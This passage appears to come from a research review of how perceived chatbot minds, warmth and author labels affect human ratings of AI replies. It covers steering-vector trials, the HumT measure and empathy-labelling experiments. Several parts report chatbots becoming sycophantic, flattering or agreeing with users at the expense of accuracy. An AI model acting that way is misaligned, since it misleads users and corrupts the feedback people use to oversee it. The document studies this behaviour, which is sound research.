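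First-party raters also partly create what they react to, since a chatbot's replies depend on what they type. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These were extreme cases, and the order of messages doesn't prove that the romantic message caused the claim. Still, a rater who asks a model how it feels will read more about feelings than one who asks the same model about something else.

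### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In ordinary use, people often talk to the same system for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a month of such use, varying in small steps a quality they called relationship-seeking. It includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of being invested in the user.

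An instruction such as "be warm" can change a chatbot's manner, but users can talk the chatbot out of it. When simulated users asked models given such instructions to behave more like a tool, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers instead changed the model's internal calculations, which users can't reach.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the output in a particular direction. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v for the steering vector, the model continues its calculation with

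h + λv

in place of h. The number λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, a positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it more formal and distant.

To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more probable. They then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals outside researchers can access. A check with 297 people confirmed that perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the amount of v added, while the text stayed coherent.

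In the main trial, 2,026 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. All measures use scales from 0 to 100.

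| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |
| Wanting to consult the AI, or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

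The trial is the strongest evidence here that a system's manner changes how much mind people see in it, because the researchers assigned the manner at random. The two consciousness questions concerned AI assistants in general, so the effect spread beyond the particular chatbot. People's impression that AI seems conscious changed about twice as much as their belief that it is conscious, so an auditor who asks raters only what they believe could miss much of the change.

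Memory raised the impression of consciousness by 4.5 points, and emotional topics by 5.4. Memory may matter partly because people see an impressive memory as a form of agency, which is how 6 of 22 participants described it in interviews for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026).

Attachment and the sense of the AI as a friend peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5), and people liked the warmest version less. But belief that AI really is conscious rose linearly with the dose, so making a chatbot more effusive might put people off and still strengthen that belief. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a dose of 0.27, which is below the peak.

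The table compares warm with cold chatbots and leaves out the unsteered model, so the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer could be smaller. Steering the model to be warmer also raised sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5 on automated tests. Those doses are more extreme than any in the trial, but participants who had a warm chatbot probably also had a more agreeable one. The trial can't show how much of the extra perceived mind came from agreement.

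The effects also changed over the month. After the first conversation, participants rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all conditions, even as people felt less understood. Ratings of helpfulness showed no comparable trend. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the single-session preferences developers typically collect overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later. If so, a programme that keeps replacing its raters will keep overestimating this, because it collects mostly first impressions.

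A separate group of 1,506 people had just one session. In a survey a month later, there was no detectable difference in beliefs about AI consciousness between those who had used warm versions and those who had used cold ones. Jacobs and colleagues found that a brief look at a chatbot's answers raises mind attribution, but they measured people soon after exposure. The two results seem to conflict, but they could both be right if the effect of a brief exposure fades.

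The trial's twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes, which a full-time professional rater exceeds on the first day. But the trial's participants discussed subjects they had chosen with a single system whose manner stayed constant, while a rater may read strangers' conversations with a dozen models. Attachment therefore seems less likely for raters. A general shift in how conscious AI seems to them is more plausible, since a rater who compares recent models all day is mostly reading text from fairly relationship-seeking systems. A first-party rater who tests one company's chatbot for months is the closest match to the trial's participants, so that rater's mind scores deserve regular checks.

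### Which raters see more mind

In two surveys, people who were more familiar with chatbots tended to attribute more consciousness to them. Kang and colleagues asked participants at the end of their survey how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. The answers correlated at 0.34 with prior knowledge of language models and at 0.31 with how often people used chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that attributions of consciousness to ChatGPT also rose with familiarity in Colombatto and Fleming's US survey.

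None of these surveys shows that knowledge or use causes people to attribute minds to chatbots. People who already find chatbots mind-like may use them more and read more about them. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that contact with a warm chatbot can raise attribution more than contact with a cold one, so it is plausible that use has some effect. Either way, a programme can't assume that experienced or technically informed raters will see a chatbot as mere software.

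In the same trial, belief in AI consciousness was 3.9 points higher among religious participants than among secular ones, and 7.1 points higher among ethnic minority participants than among white ones. It was 0.13 points lower for each additional year of age, or about 5 points over forty years. Heavy users of AI were more attached to the chatbot than people who had rarely or never used AI, scoring 11.4 points higher on sadness at the end of the week. Participants' attitudes before the trial were the best predictors. Those who already liked the idea of sociable AI often scored more than 15 points higher on attachment and related measures than those who were sceptical.

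Screening raters by religion or ethnicity would be discriminatory, and a gap of a few points between averages is no guide to an individual anyway. What a programme needs to know is whether some raters respond more strongly to a chatbot's manner. Suppose that a rater's score for a reply is

score = q + t + cx

where q is the reply's quality, t is the rater's general generosity towards chatbots, x is how warm the reply is, and c is how strongly that rater responds to warmth. When the rater compares replies A and B, the difference is

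(q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B).

The general generosity t raises both scores equally, so it cancels out, and only c can change which reply wins. A rater who sees a lot of mind in every chatbot may therefore distort the scores of single replies without distorting side-by-side comparisons.

Kirk and colleagues examined a similar question. They ran 104 tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effect of emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This suggests the groups differ mainly in t. But a strict correction across 104 tests can hide modest differences, and individual participants in Kang's study clearly responded to different features. It's therefore safer to estimate c from each rater's own choices than to infer it from a demographic group.

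Loneliness is another possible influence. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted higher ratings of a chatbot's experience but not of its agency. The link with experience depended on previous exposure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with poorer social lives found the chatbot less engaging but were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Lonely raters may therefore not simply prefer whatever a chatbot produces.

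Users of companion apps give their chatbots the highest scores for sentience. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, gave their chatbot an average of 5.43, compared with 2.14 from ChatGPT users. The gap is slightly more than one standard deviation. Replika's design or long relationships with a chatbot could encourage users to see it as sentient, or people already inclined to see a mind in software could be more likely to choose such an app.

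In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to spend 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or playing word games. They concluded that the chatbot's effect on people's social lives depended on how much those people anthropomorphised it. That conclusion is still partly correlational, because the study did not randomly assign how much people anthropomorphised the chatbot.

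A recruitment survey that asks only about companion apps would miss many of the people it is meant to find. In the UK sample, a third of people said they had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used a product made for the purpose. The survey should ask what people use chatbots for as well as which ones they use.

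## Rating responses: how human-sounding text scores

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner made AI seem more conscious but had almost no effect on how helpful people found it. Cheng and colleagues point out that much research on giving chatbots personalities and good manners is based on the expectation that raters prefer replies that sound like a person. They tested this by scoring the tone of a very large number of replies that had already won or lost a comparison.

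### How HumT works

Their measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 as a rough guide to who would be likely to say something. GPT-2 can give any string of text a probability by estimating how likely each piece is after the pieces before it and multiplying the estimates together. To score a reply, the researchers:

1. take its first 300 characters, s
2. put "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of s, and have GPT-2 calculate the probability of each result
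3. add the probabilities for "He said" and "She said", divide by the probability for "It said", and take the natural logarithm

As a formula, this is

HumT(s) = log [ (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) ].

Suppose GPT-2 gives "Hello!" a probability of 0.004 with "He said" in front, 0.005 with "She said" and 0.003 with "It said". (These numbers are invented.) The score is then

log [ (0.004 + 0.005) / 0.003 ] = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

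If a line of computer code has probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0004, its score is

log [ (0.0001 + 0.0001) / 0.0004 ] = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The researchers treat text with a positive score as human-like and text with a negative score as not human-like. The printed formula takes the log of the sum of two probabilities divided by a third, so a text that is equally probable in all three cases scores log 2, about 0.69, rather than zero. This offset is the same for every text, so it cancels out when the researchers compare replies.

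Chatbot replies with high scores contain a lot of warm language and pronouns, especially "I". "You can call me Claude", for example, scores above zero. Replies with low scores are more analytical and have longer words and sentences. To check the measure, four students who knew the project judged whether 120 texts seemed to come from a human-like source. They agreed fairly well, and their judgments tended to match the scores.

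Because of the 300-character limit, HumT scores only about the first 50 words of a reply. A reply that opens with "Happy to help!" and continues with two pages of impersonal instructions is therefore scored on its opening.

### Preferred replies sounded slightly less human

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that pair a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. Overall, the preferred responses had lower HumT scores than the rejected ones. Developers use three of the datasets (Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) to train models. The other two record the choices of people using chatbots. LMSys Chatbot Arena has votes from about 14,000 internet addresses, and PRISM has ratings from about 1,500 people across 75 countries.

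The differences are small. The largest was in PRISM, where rejected responses averaged about 0.08 and preferred ones about 0.04. (The paper's text gives these two figures the other way round, which would contradict its conclusion.) Undoing the logarithm gives ratios of e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 and e^0.04 ≈ 1.04, so the researchers describe the preferred responses as 4% less human-like. The 4% compares two averages, so it doesn't show how often raters chose the less human-like response.

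An AI model supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so that dataset can't show what people like.

When the researchers sorted Chatbot Arena prompts into ten topics, they found the preference for a less human tone in all of them, including life advice and creative writing, although the difference for maths questions wasn't significant. In PRISM, the preference didn't differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

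Greetings may have been an exception. When PRISM users were just saying hello, the responses they preferred were 3% more human-like than the ones they rejected, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A preference in this direction makes sense, since few people would choose "State your query" over "Hi! How can I help you?" The evidence of an exception is firmer in RewardBench, a benchmark for testing reward models. In its general chat section, the responses marked as correct were significantly more human-like than the rejected ones.

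### What raters said about tone

The researchers also used a training method called DumT to make a version of Meta's Llama 3 sound less human, and had 492 people in the US compare its replies with those of the ordinary version. They chose 500 prompts on which the two versions clearly differed in tone. The less human-sounding version won on 40% of the prompts and the ordinary one on 36%, which isn't a significant difference.

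Some participants explained their choices. Those who preferred the ordinary version called it friendly, personable or engaging, and one wrote "More human and friendly which I prefer". Those who preferred the less human version often said it was less wordy or gave more detail. These comments are about how much information the reply contained, which could be improved without changing its tone.

Others thought the human-sounding replies were fake. One prompt came from a parent who needed to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The ordinary version began by saying it was very sorry, and one participant objected because AI systems "do not feel things". Another disliked AI that pretends to care.

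These objections depend on what the rater thinks a chatbot is. Someone who is sure that chatbots feel nothing may mark an apology down as a pretence, but someone who thinks a chatbot might be sorry has less reason to. If so, the same sentence gains points with some raters and loses them with others, and the effects could cancel out in the average. The study didn't measure how much mind each participant saw in the chatbot, so it can't confirm this.

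### What else differs between winners and losers

Nobody varied tone on purpose in the five datasets, so the preferred and rejected replies also differ in many other ways, including how good the models were. When a user asked "how old are you?", one chatbot answered that it was 30 years old and lost to another that said it was an AI without a physical form. The losing reply sounds more human but is also false. In another pair, a model politely asked for more context on a programming question and lost to GPT-4, which answered it.

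Length is another likely influence. Among chatbot replies, those with the highest HumT scores have fewer words than those with the lowest. If raters tend to choose longer replies, they will also tend to choose less human ones, even if they don't care about tone at all. For example, suppose that the longer reply wins 60% of the time, and that the longer reply is also the less human one in 60% of pairs. If tone has no influence of its own, the less human reply wins

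0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of comparisons. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this would be a highly significant preference for something that no rater had considered.

In one of RewardBench's maths sets, an extreme case, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A rater who checked only the maths would seem to strongly dislike the first person. Regression can adjust for differences like these, but only if someone has measured them.

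The researchers also built a warmth score the same way as HumT, by comparing phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". Among chatbot replies, it correlated with HumT at only 0.45, compared with 0.87 for a similar score for social closeness. Preferred replies were also slightly less warm on average, but many replies sound human without being warm, such as a curt "I think you're misguided".

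### Changing the tone on purpose

An experiment can separate tone from some of these other differences. Myra Cheng, who led the work on HumT, also led *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which included such an experiment. In it, 804 US adults imagined that they were in one of four personal disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in all four, forum users had decided that the person asking had. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage.

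Each participant read one of four versions of an AI model's reply, chosen at random. The reply said that the participant was either in the right or in the wrong, and its style was either machine-like and neutral or human-like and warm. Participants rated the reply's quality from 1 to 7. They also rated how likely they would be to use the model again, how capable they thought it was (performance trust) and how much integrity they thought it had (moral trust).

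The full results are in a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Let A be 1 if the reply agrees with the participant and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be 1 if the style is human-like and 0 if it is machine-like. The estimate for rated quality is then

quality = baseline + 0.64A + 0.26H − 0.42AH.

The last term applies only when the reply both agrees and sounds human, so 0.26 is the effect of a human-like style on a reply that disagrees. For a reply that agrees, the effect is 0.26 − 0.42 = −0.16. The table gives the summed coefficients for all four outcomes, in points relative to a machine-like reply that disagrees.

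| Outcome | Disagrees, human-like | Agrees, machine-like | Agrees, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.26 | +0.64 | +0.48 |
| Moral trust | +0.41 | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Performance trust | +0.16 | +0.47 | +0.25 |
| Would use again | +0.23 | +0.83 | +0.49 |

The reply that agrees in a neutral, machine-like style has the highest estimate on every measure. Among machine-like replies, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of agreement on quality is 0.30 to 0.97. Among replies that disagree, the interval for the effect of style on quality is −0.07 to 0.59, so the experiment doesn't show that style affected quality.

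The preprint reported that a human-like style raised moral trust, but this effect was not significant in the journal version, which corrects for the chance findings that come from testing many outcomes. The only significant result involving style was an interaction, in which agreement raised moral trust less when the reply also sounded human. The journal version gives the size of this interaction as −0.57. The preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for willingness to use the model again, so one number may have been copied from the wrong row. Either value is negative, so the conclusion is the same.

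A human-like style may have helped only when the replies told people they were wrong, and that may have been because those replies were kinder. GPT-4o was supposed to rewrite the neutral replies in the tone of a close friend without changing their content. In the pregnancy dispute, the neutral version called the man's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity was probably why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly version left out the remark about his sister-in-law, called the announcement "a bit insensitive" and ended with encouragement and a heart. Most people would probably find the friendly version easier to accept, even from a machine.

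Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar interaction in live conversations. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either complimented them or stayed neutral, and that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view. Compliments raised trust by increasing social presence, the sense that someone else is there. But when a complimentary chatbot also moved towards the user's opinion, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, while the same shift had the opposite effect for a neutral chatbot. Sun and Wang suggest that one friendly signal seems sincere but several together make people suspect a motive.

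In the sycophancy research, the AI models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and usually expressed agreement in neutral, academic-sounding language (Stanford University, 2026). Participants described agreeing and disagreeing models as objective equally often. An auditor who searches for gushing replies would miss this kind of agreement, and making a chatbot sound less human wouldn't necessarily remove it.

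In ordinary chatbots, warmth and agreement often occur together. When Kirk and colleagues steered a model to be warmer, it also became more sycophantic. Raters who choose a warm reply from such a model may be choosing it because it agrees with them.

### Preferring the answer that looks less human

People can also like an answer while doubting that a person wrote it. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) compared AI-written answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The researchers showed 400 pairs of answers to 100 university students without telling them which was which. For each pair, the students chose the answer that looked more like a real user of the site had written it, and the one they would rather like or endorse. The researchers took the majority choice for each pair.

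A model wrote some of the AI answers without an example and others after seeing a real answer. The researchers revised the rest to remove unnecessary explanation.

| Type of AI answer | Pairs | Looked more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without an example | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Revised to explain less | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% |

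The students were very good at spotting the AI answers written without an example, yet preferred them in most pairs. Even so, AI answers won most often when they also looked human. Zhang and colleagues report how often the two majority choices differed, which is enough to calculate the number of pairs with each combination of choices. In 84 of the 400 pairs, the AI answer looked more human than the real one, and students preferred it in 72 of those, or 86%. In the other 316 pairs, they preferred the AI answer in 183, or 58%. The same pattern holds within each of the three types.

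This still doesn't show that the AI answers won because they looked human. Students may have been more willing to believe a person wrote an answer if they liked it. The researchers acknowledge that one choice could have influenced the other, since both questions were on the same page. AI answers may also beat forum posts because they are more complete, which would explain why they won even when nobody took them for human.

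Zhang and colleagues also found that votes on the sites themselves favoured vivid, memorable expression and, to a lesser extent, emotion, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. These correlations are small, around 0.2 for expression, but they suggest that forum readers and paid raters comparing two answers side by side could reward different things.

### Which claims hold up

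The evidence doesn't show that sounding human generally raises a chatbot's ratings. In the preference datasets, the preferred replies sounded slightly less human on average, and in the experiment on personal disputes, style had no clear effect on rated quality. Making a chatbot chattier could easily fail to improve its ratings, particularly on factual questions. For the question about Levaquin, raters would probably prefer a plain statement of the dose to the rambling reply that opens with "Oh, hey!", since they often complain about wordiness.

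The evidence also doesn't establish that raters dislike a human tone. It consists mainly of correlations in datasets where the more human reply was often shorter or worse. When people compared two versions of Llama 3 that clearly differed in tone, neither had a significant advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI answers did better when they looked human. A human tone may well help in situations such as greeting someone or giving them unwelcome news, but the evidence for both is weak.

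The best-supported claim is that agreement raises ratings. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and those whose chatbot took their side rated its responses 0.46 points higher. The researchers instructed both versions to be polite and empathic, so a difference in friendliness is unlikely to explain the gap. A programme that collects ratings on personal advice should therefore check whether raters reward agreement before checking whether they reward warmth.

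Mind attribution may affect ratings even if tone doesn't. Sun and Wang measured social presence, which is related to mind attribution but isn't the same, and their outcome was trust rather than preference. To test whether mind attribution itself distorts ratings, researchers need to keep the reply's wording fixed and change only what raters believe about its author.

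## Rating the same response under a different belief about its author

Researchers can change only what raters believe about a reply's source by showing everyone the same reply and randomly labeling it, for each rater, as written by a person or an AI. This isolates the effect of belief better than rewriting the reply, which usually changes more than the tone.

This method usually requires researchers to deceive some participants, and it works only if participants notice the label and believe it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) put a line about the author above a 200-word story, and 14% of their 300 readers couldn't correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written it. A label can also change readers' beliefs that have little to do with minds, such as how long they think the author spent on the work.

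### Replies that are supposed to show empathy

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. In the first, as described in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), participants were told that their partner was either an AI or another participant, wrote about a recent emotional experience, and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but people who thought a person had written theirs found it more empathic.

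People who believed a human wrote the response rated it, on average, 0.34 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d). A randomly chosen person from this group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger difference, d = 0.47. Across nine experiments, Rubin and colleagues found the effect with short and long replies, different delays and different models.

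Participants in this design know who their partner is before they write, so the label could change their stories and, in turn, the AI's replies. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 334 people exchanged written answers to personal questions with a supposed partner. People or an AI had written the partner's answers in advance, so the label could not affect them, and the researchers varied the label independently of who wrote the answers. On a nine-step scale of closeness, participants averaged 4.17 when they thought the partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI.

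Labeling the partner an AI instead of a human also reduced the average amount people wrote, from 198 words to 182. With a live chatbot, shorter messages would give the model less to respond to, and its replies might get worse. An experiment on first-party ratings therefore doesn't hold q fixed unless participants see the label only after the conversation.

Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Zhao similarly found that the label clearly affected ratings of these two kinds of empathy, but its effect on ratings of how much understanding the reply showed was smaller and not statistically significant.

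This result fits mind attribution best. People readily attribute some agency to chatbots but very little experience, so they might accept "I can see why that upset you" from an AI and still find "my heart aches for you" hollow. They could also object to the second sentence because they think it's insincere, which is a judgment about honesty as well as minds.

Suspicion alone may lower a rating. In Rubin's experiments, people who suspected that an AI had helped their human partner found the reply less empathic. But Rubin didn't assign the suspicion at random, so a generic reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Zhao found no significant link in the smaller sample.

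### A physician's reply and a chatbot's reply

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), a different team with a similar name, varied both the text and the label in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*. They used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each paired with a real physician's answer and a chatbot's answer. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one answer, and was told, correctly or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

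| Rating | Chatbot's text, "physician" | Chatbot's text, "chatbot" | Physician's text, "physician" | Physician's text, "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |

The physician label raised empathy ratings by 0.35 points for the chatbot's text and 0.25 for the physician's. The chatbot's text scored about 1 point higher than the physician's under either label. The difference between the two label effects wasn't significant, so the label and the text seem to contribute separately. But the analysis compared averages for about 60 questions and could easily have missed a modest interaction.

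The text mattered about three times as much as the label, so the chatbot's replies were still rated higher when the labels were accurate (3.30 against 2.58). The comparison favored the chatbot somewhat, because the doctors were answering strangers on a forum. Coders who didn't know the source found more reassurance and validation in the chatbot's replies, and much less sign of hurry. But Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that raters also preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis-line responders, even when they knew the source of each reply.

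The exclusions are a bigger concern. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only the 1,454 who passed three checks, one of which was naming the supposed author correctly. Of these, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups began at equal size, people who saw the chatbot label passed about half as often. Those who did pass may have been unusually attentive or willing to believe the label, so the two groups may no longer be comparable.

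The first experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) avoided this problem by analysing everyone who finished it. Its 1,050 participants saw the same four exchanges on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Those who thought a physician had written the advice rated it as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than those who thought an AI had. The label did not affect how easy the advice seemed to understand. A second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, found the same pattern.

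The effect on reliability ratings matters most for a feedback programme, because who wrote a paragraph about reflux doesn't change whether it is correct. A rater who knows nothing about reflux could sensibly trust a physician more, but one whose job is to check the facts should give the paragraph the same score under both labels. How caring a reply seems, however, may reasonably depend on who wrote it, since readers partly want to know whether anybody cares.

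### Choosing between two labelled texts

Labels also affect choices between two responses. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 choices from online workers, who compared a human text with an AI text that had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions for a literary task based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. Their 556 participants and 13 AI models read a passage from the book next to GPT-4's attempt at the same style, then chose the one that matched the style better. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI text.

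| Study | Judges and task | No labels | Correct | Swapped | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | People, rephrased paragraphs | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | People, news summaries | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | People, persuasive writing | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 | 32.1 |
| Haverals and Martin | People, literary style | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
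| Haverals and Martin | AI models, literary style | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

The last column overstates how much labels would matter in most rating tasks, because swapping them moves the favoured label from one text to the other. Among Haverals and Martin's human judges, GPT-4 lost 7.5 points with correct labels and gained 6.2 with swapped labels, compared with no labels.

Two labels side by side also make it fairly obvious what the researchers are studying, and some participants may have chosen the human text because they thought they were supposed to. Even in Zhu's condition without labels, workers had to guess which text was human before they chose one, so they were thinking about authorship there too. Their guesses were close to chance for two of the three tasks.

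Zhu and colleagues warn that a preference for replies labelled as human could affect RLHF. This could happen when raters compare a chatbot's reply with a human-written one and know which is which. But most preference ratings compare two AI replies, and a label that both share can't directly bias raters towards either one.

The result for AI judges matters because developers also use models to produce preferences, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice during training. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should remove authors' names from the text being judged, since the models' choices shifted more than twice as much as people's.

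### Effort, competence and sincerity

All these experiments compare a person with an AI, and people believe those two differ in many ways besides having a mind. In the experiment by Todasco and Cesare, Claude had written both of the stories, and the author line named either "J. Taylor", a fiction writer, or Claude, or was missing. Among the 254 readers who passed the checks, average ratings out of 7 were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences weren't significant. But readers estimated that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on the story and Claude only 6. (These are geometric means, which keep a few enormous guesses from dominating.)

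Readers who thought the story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more. They may have been rewarding effort, or they may have enjoyed the story and concluded that someone must have worked hard on it. If they were rewarding effort, an AI label could lower a rating even if the reader never thought about minds. The study was too small to detect a slight penalty for the AI label, and its average hid some differences between readers. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while people who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

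Readers judge effort from the reply itself as well as from the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whether a person or an AI would respond to a sad situation, and told them the truth about the source. Participants mostly chose a person, but they rated the AI's replies as more effortful. They read replies only from the source they had picked, so the AI's ratings came disproportionately from people who were well disposed to it. Even so, a long and attentive reply can apparently look like hard work even when readers know that a machine produced it in seconds.

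The obvious difference between the physician and AI labels in the medical experiments is competence. A physician has training, a licence and a personal stake in being right. Reis and colleagues also tested a third label, which credited the advice to a physician working with AI. It scored about the same as the AI label, and both scored lower than the physician-only label. If people valued having a mind behind the advice, the joint label should have scored higher than the AI label. Participants may have suspected that the physician had only glanced at the AI's work. The joint label was the accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited it.

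Haverals and Martin's test of human judges had a similar problem, since one label named Queneau, a celebrated French author, and the other named GPT-4. The researchers later tried plainer labels, and even "written by an award-winning AI", and the bias remained. But they tested these labels only on AI models, so some of the bias among human judges could be respect for Queneau.

For a cleaner test of mind attribution, researchers could tell everyone that an AI wrote the reply and vary only the description of that AI, as in the opening example ("understands and cares" or "predicts text"). The experiment on AI companions described earlier varied its descriptions in roughly this way. Even these descriptions could change how competent a system seems, so researchers should measure perceived competence and effort as well as agency and experience, and look for wording that changes only the last two.

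### Rating a machine to its face

A rater who is certain that the source is a machine might still rate it more generously when the machine itself asks for the rating. The experiment with the self-praising computer tutor, described earlier, tested this. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two studies with this design, the first using text and the second using a computer with a voice. Each had 30 participants, some of whom answered on paper instead of on a computer. Those who answered on the computer they were rating gave more positive ratings than the others, and their ratings varied less.

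Heyselaar's 2023 replication compared the two computer conditions. The lesson consisted of 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the computer told all participants that they had got eight of the 12 test questions right. Participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "warm". The computer never called itself "I" or mentioned feelings, so any politeness was a response to very few humanlike cues.

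The original study found a gap of 5.6 against 4.5, but Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average rating of 5.7 on both computers. The variation in their answers didn't differ significantly between the computers either. In the original study, answers given on the same computer had varied less, as they do when people all tell the same white lie.

The replication clearly contradicts the original difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But a rough calculation from the size of Heyselaar's groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, so a politeness effect as small as the label effect in the medical experiments could still exist.

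Both new averages are also close to the original polite group's average. This fits Heyselaar's suggestion that participants thought the computers were connected and were polite to both. We would also expect it if Dutch students in 2022 liked the lesson more than Stanford students had decades before. Asking participants who they thought would see their answers would help decide between these explanations.

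No one seems to have published a test of this design with a language model between 2024 and 2026. This is surprising, because many products collect ratings in the same window as the conversation.

The nearest evidence concerns how politely people write to chatbots. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,684 people. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), politeness fell faster over a session with an AI than with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the fall. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in about 250,000 conversations. The tone was blunt (terse commands with no softening) in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%.

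So most people evidently don't feel obliged to say please to a chatbot while they work, but they might still be reluctant to tell it directly that it did badly. A diner can be rude to a waiter and still say the meal was good when the waiter asks.

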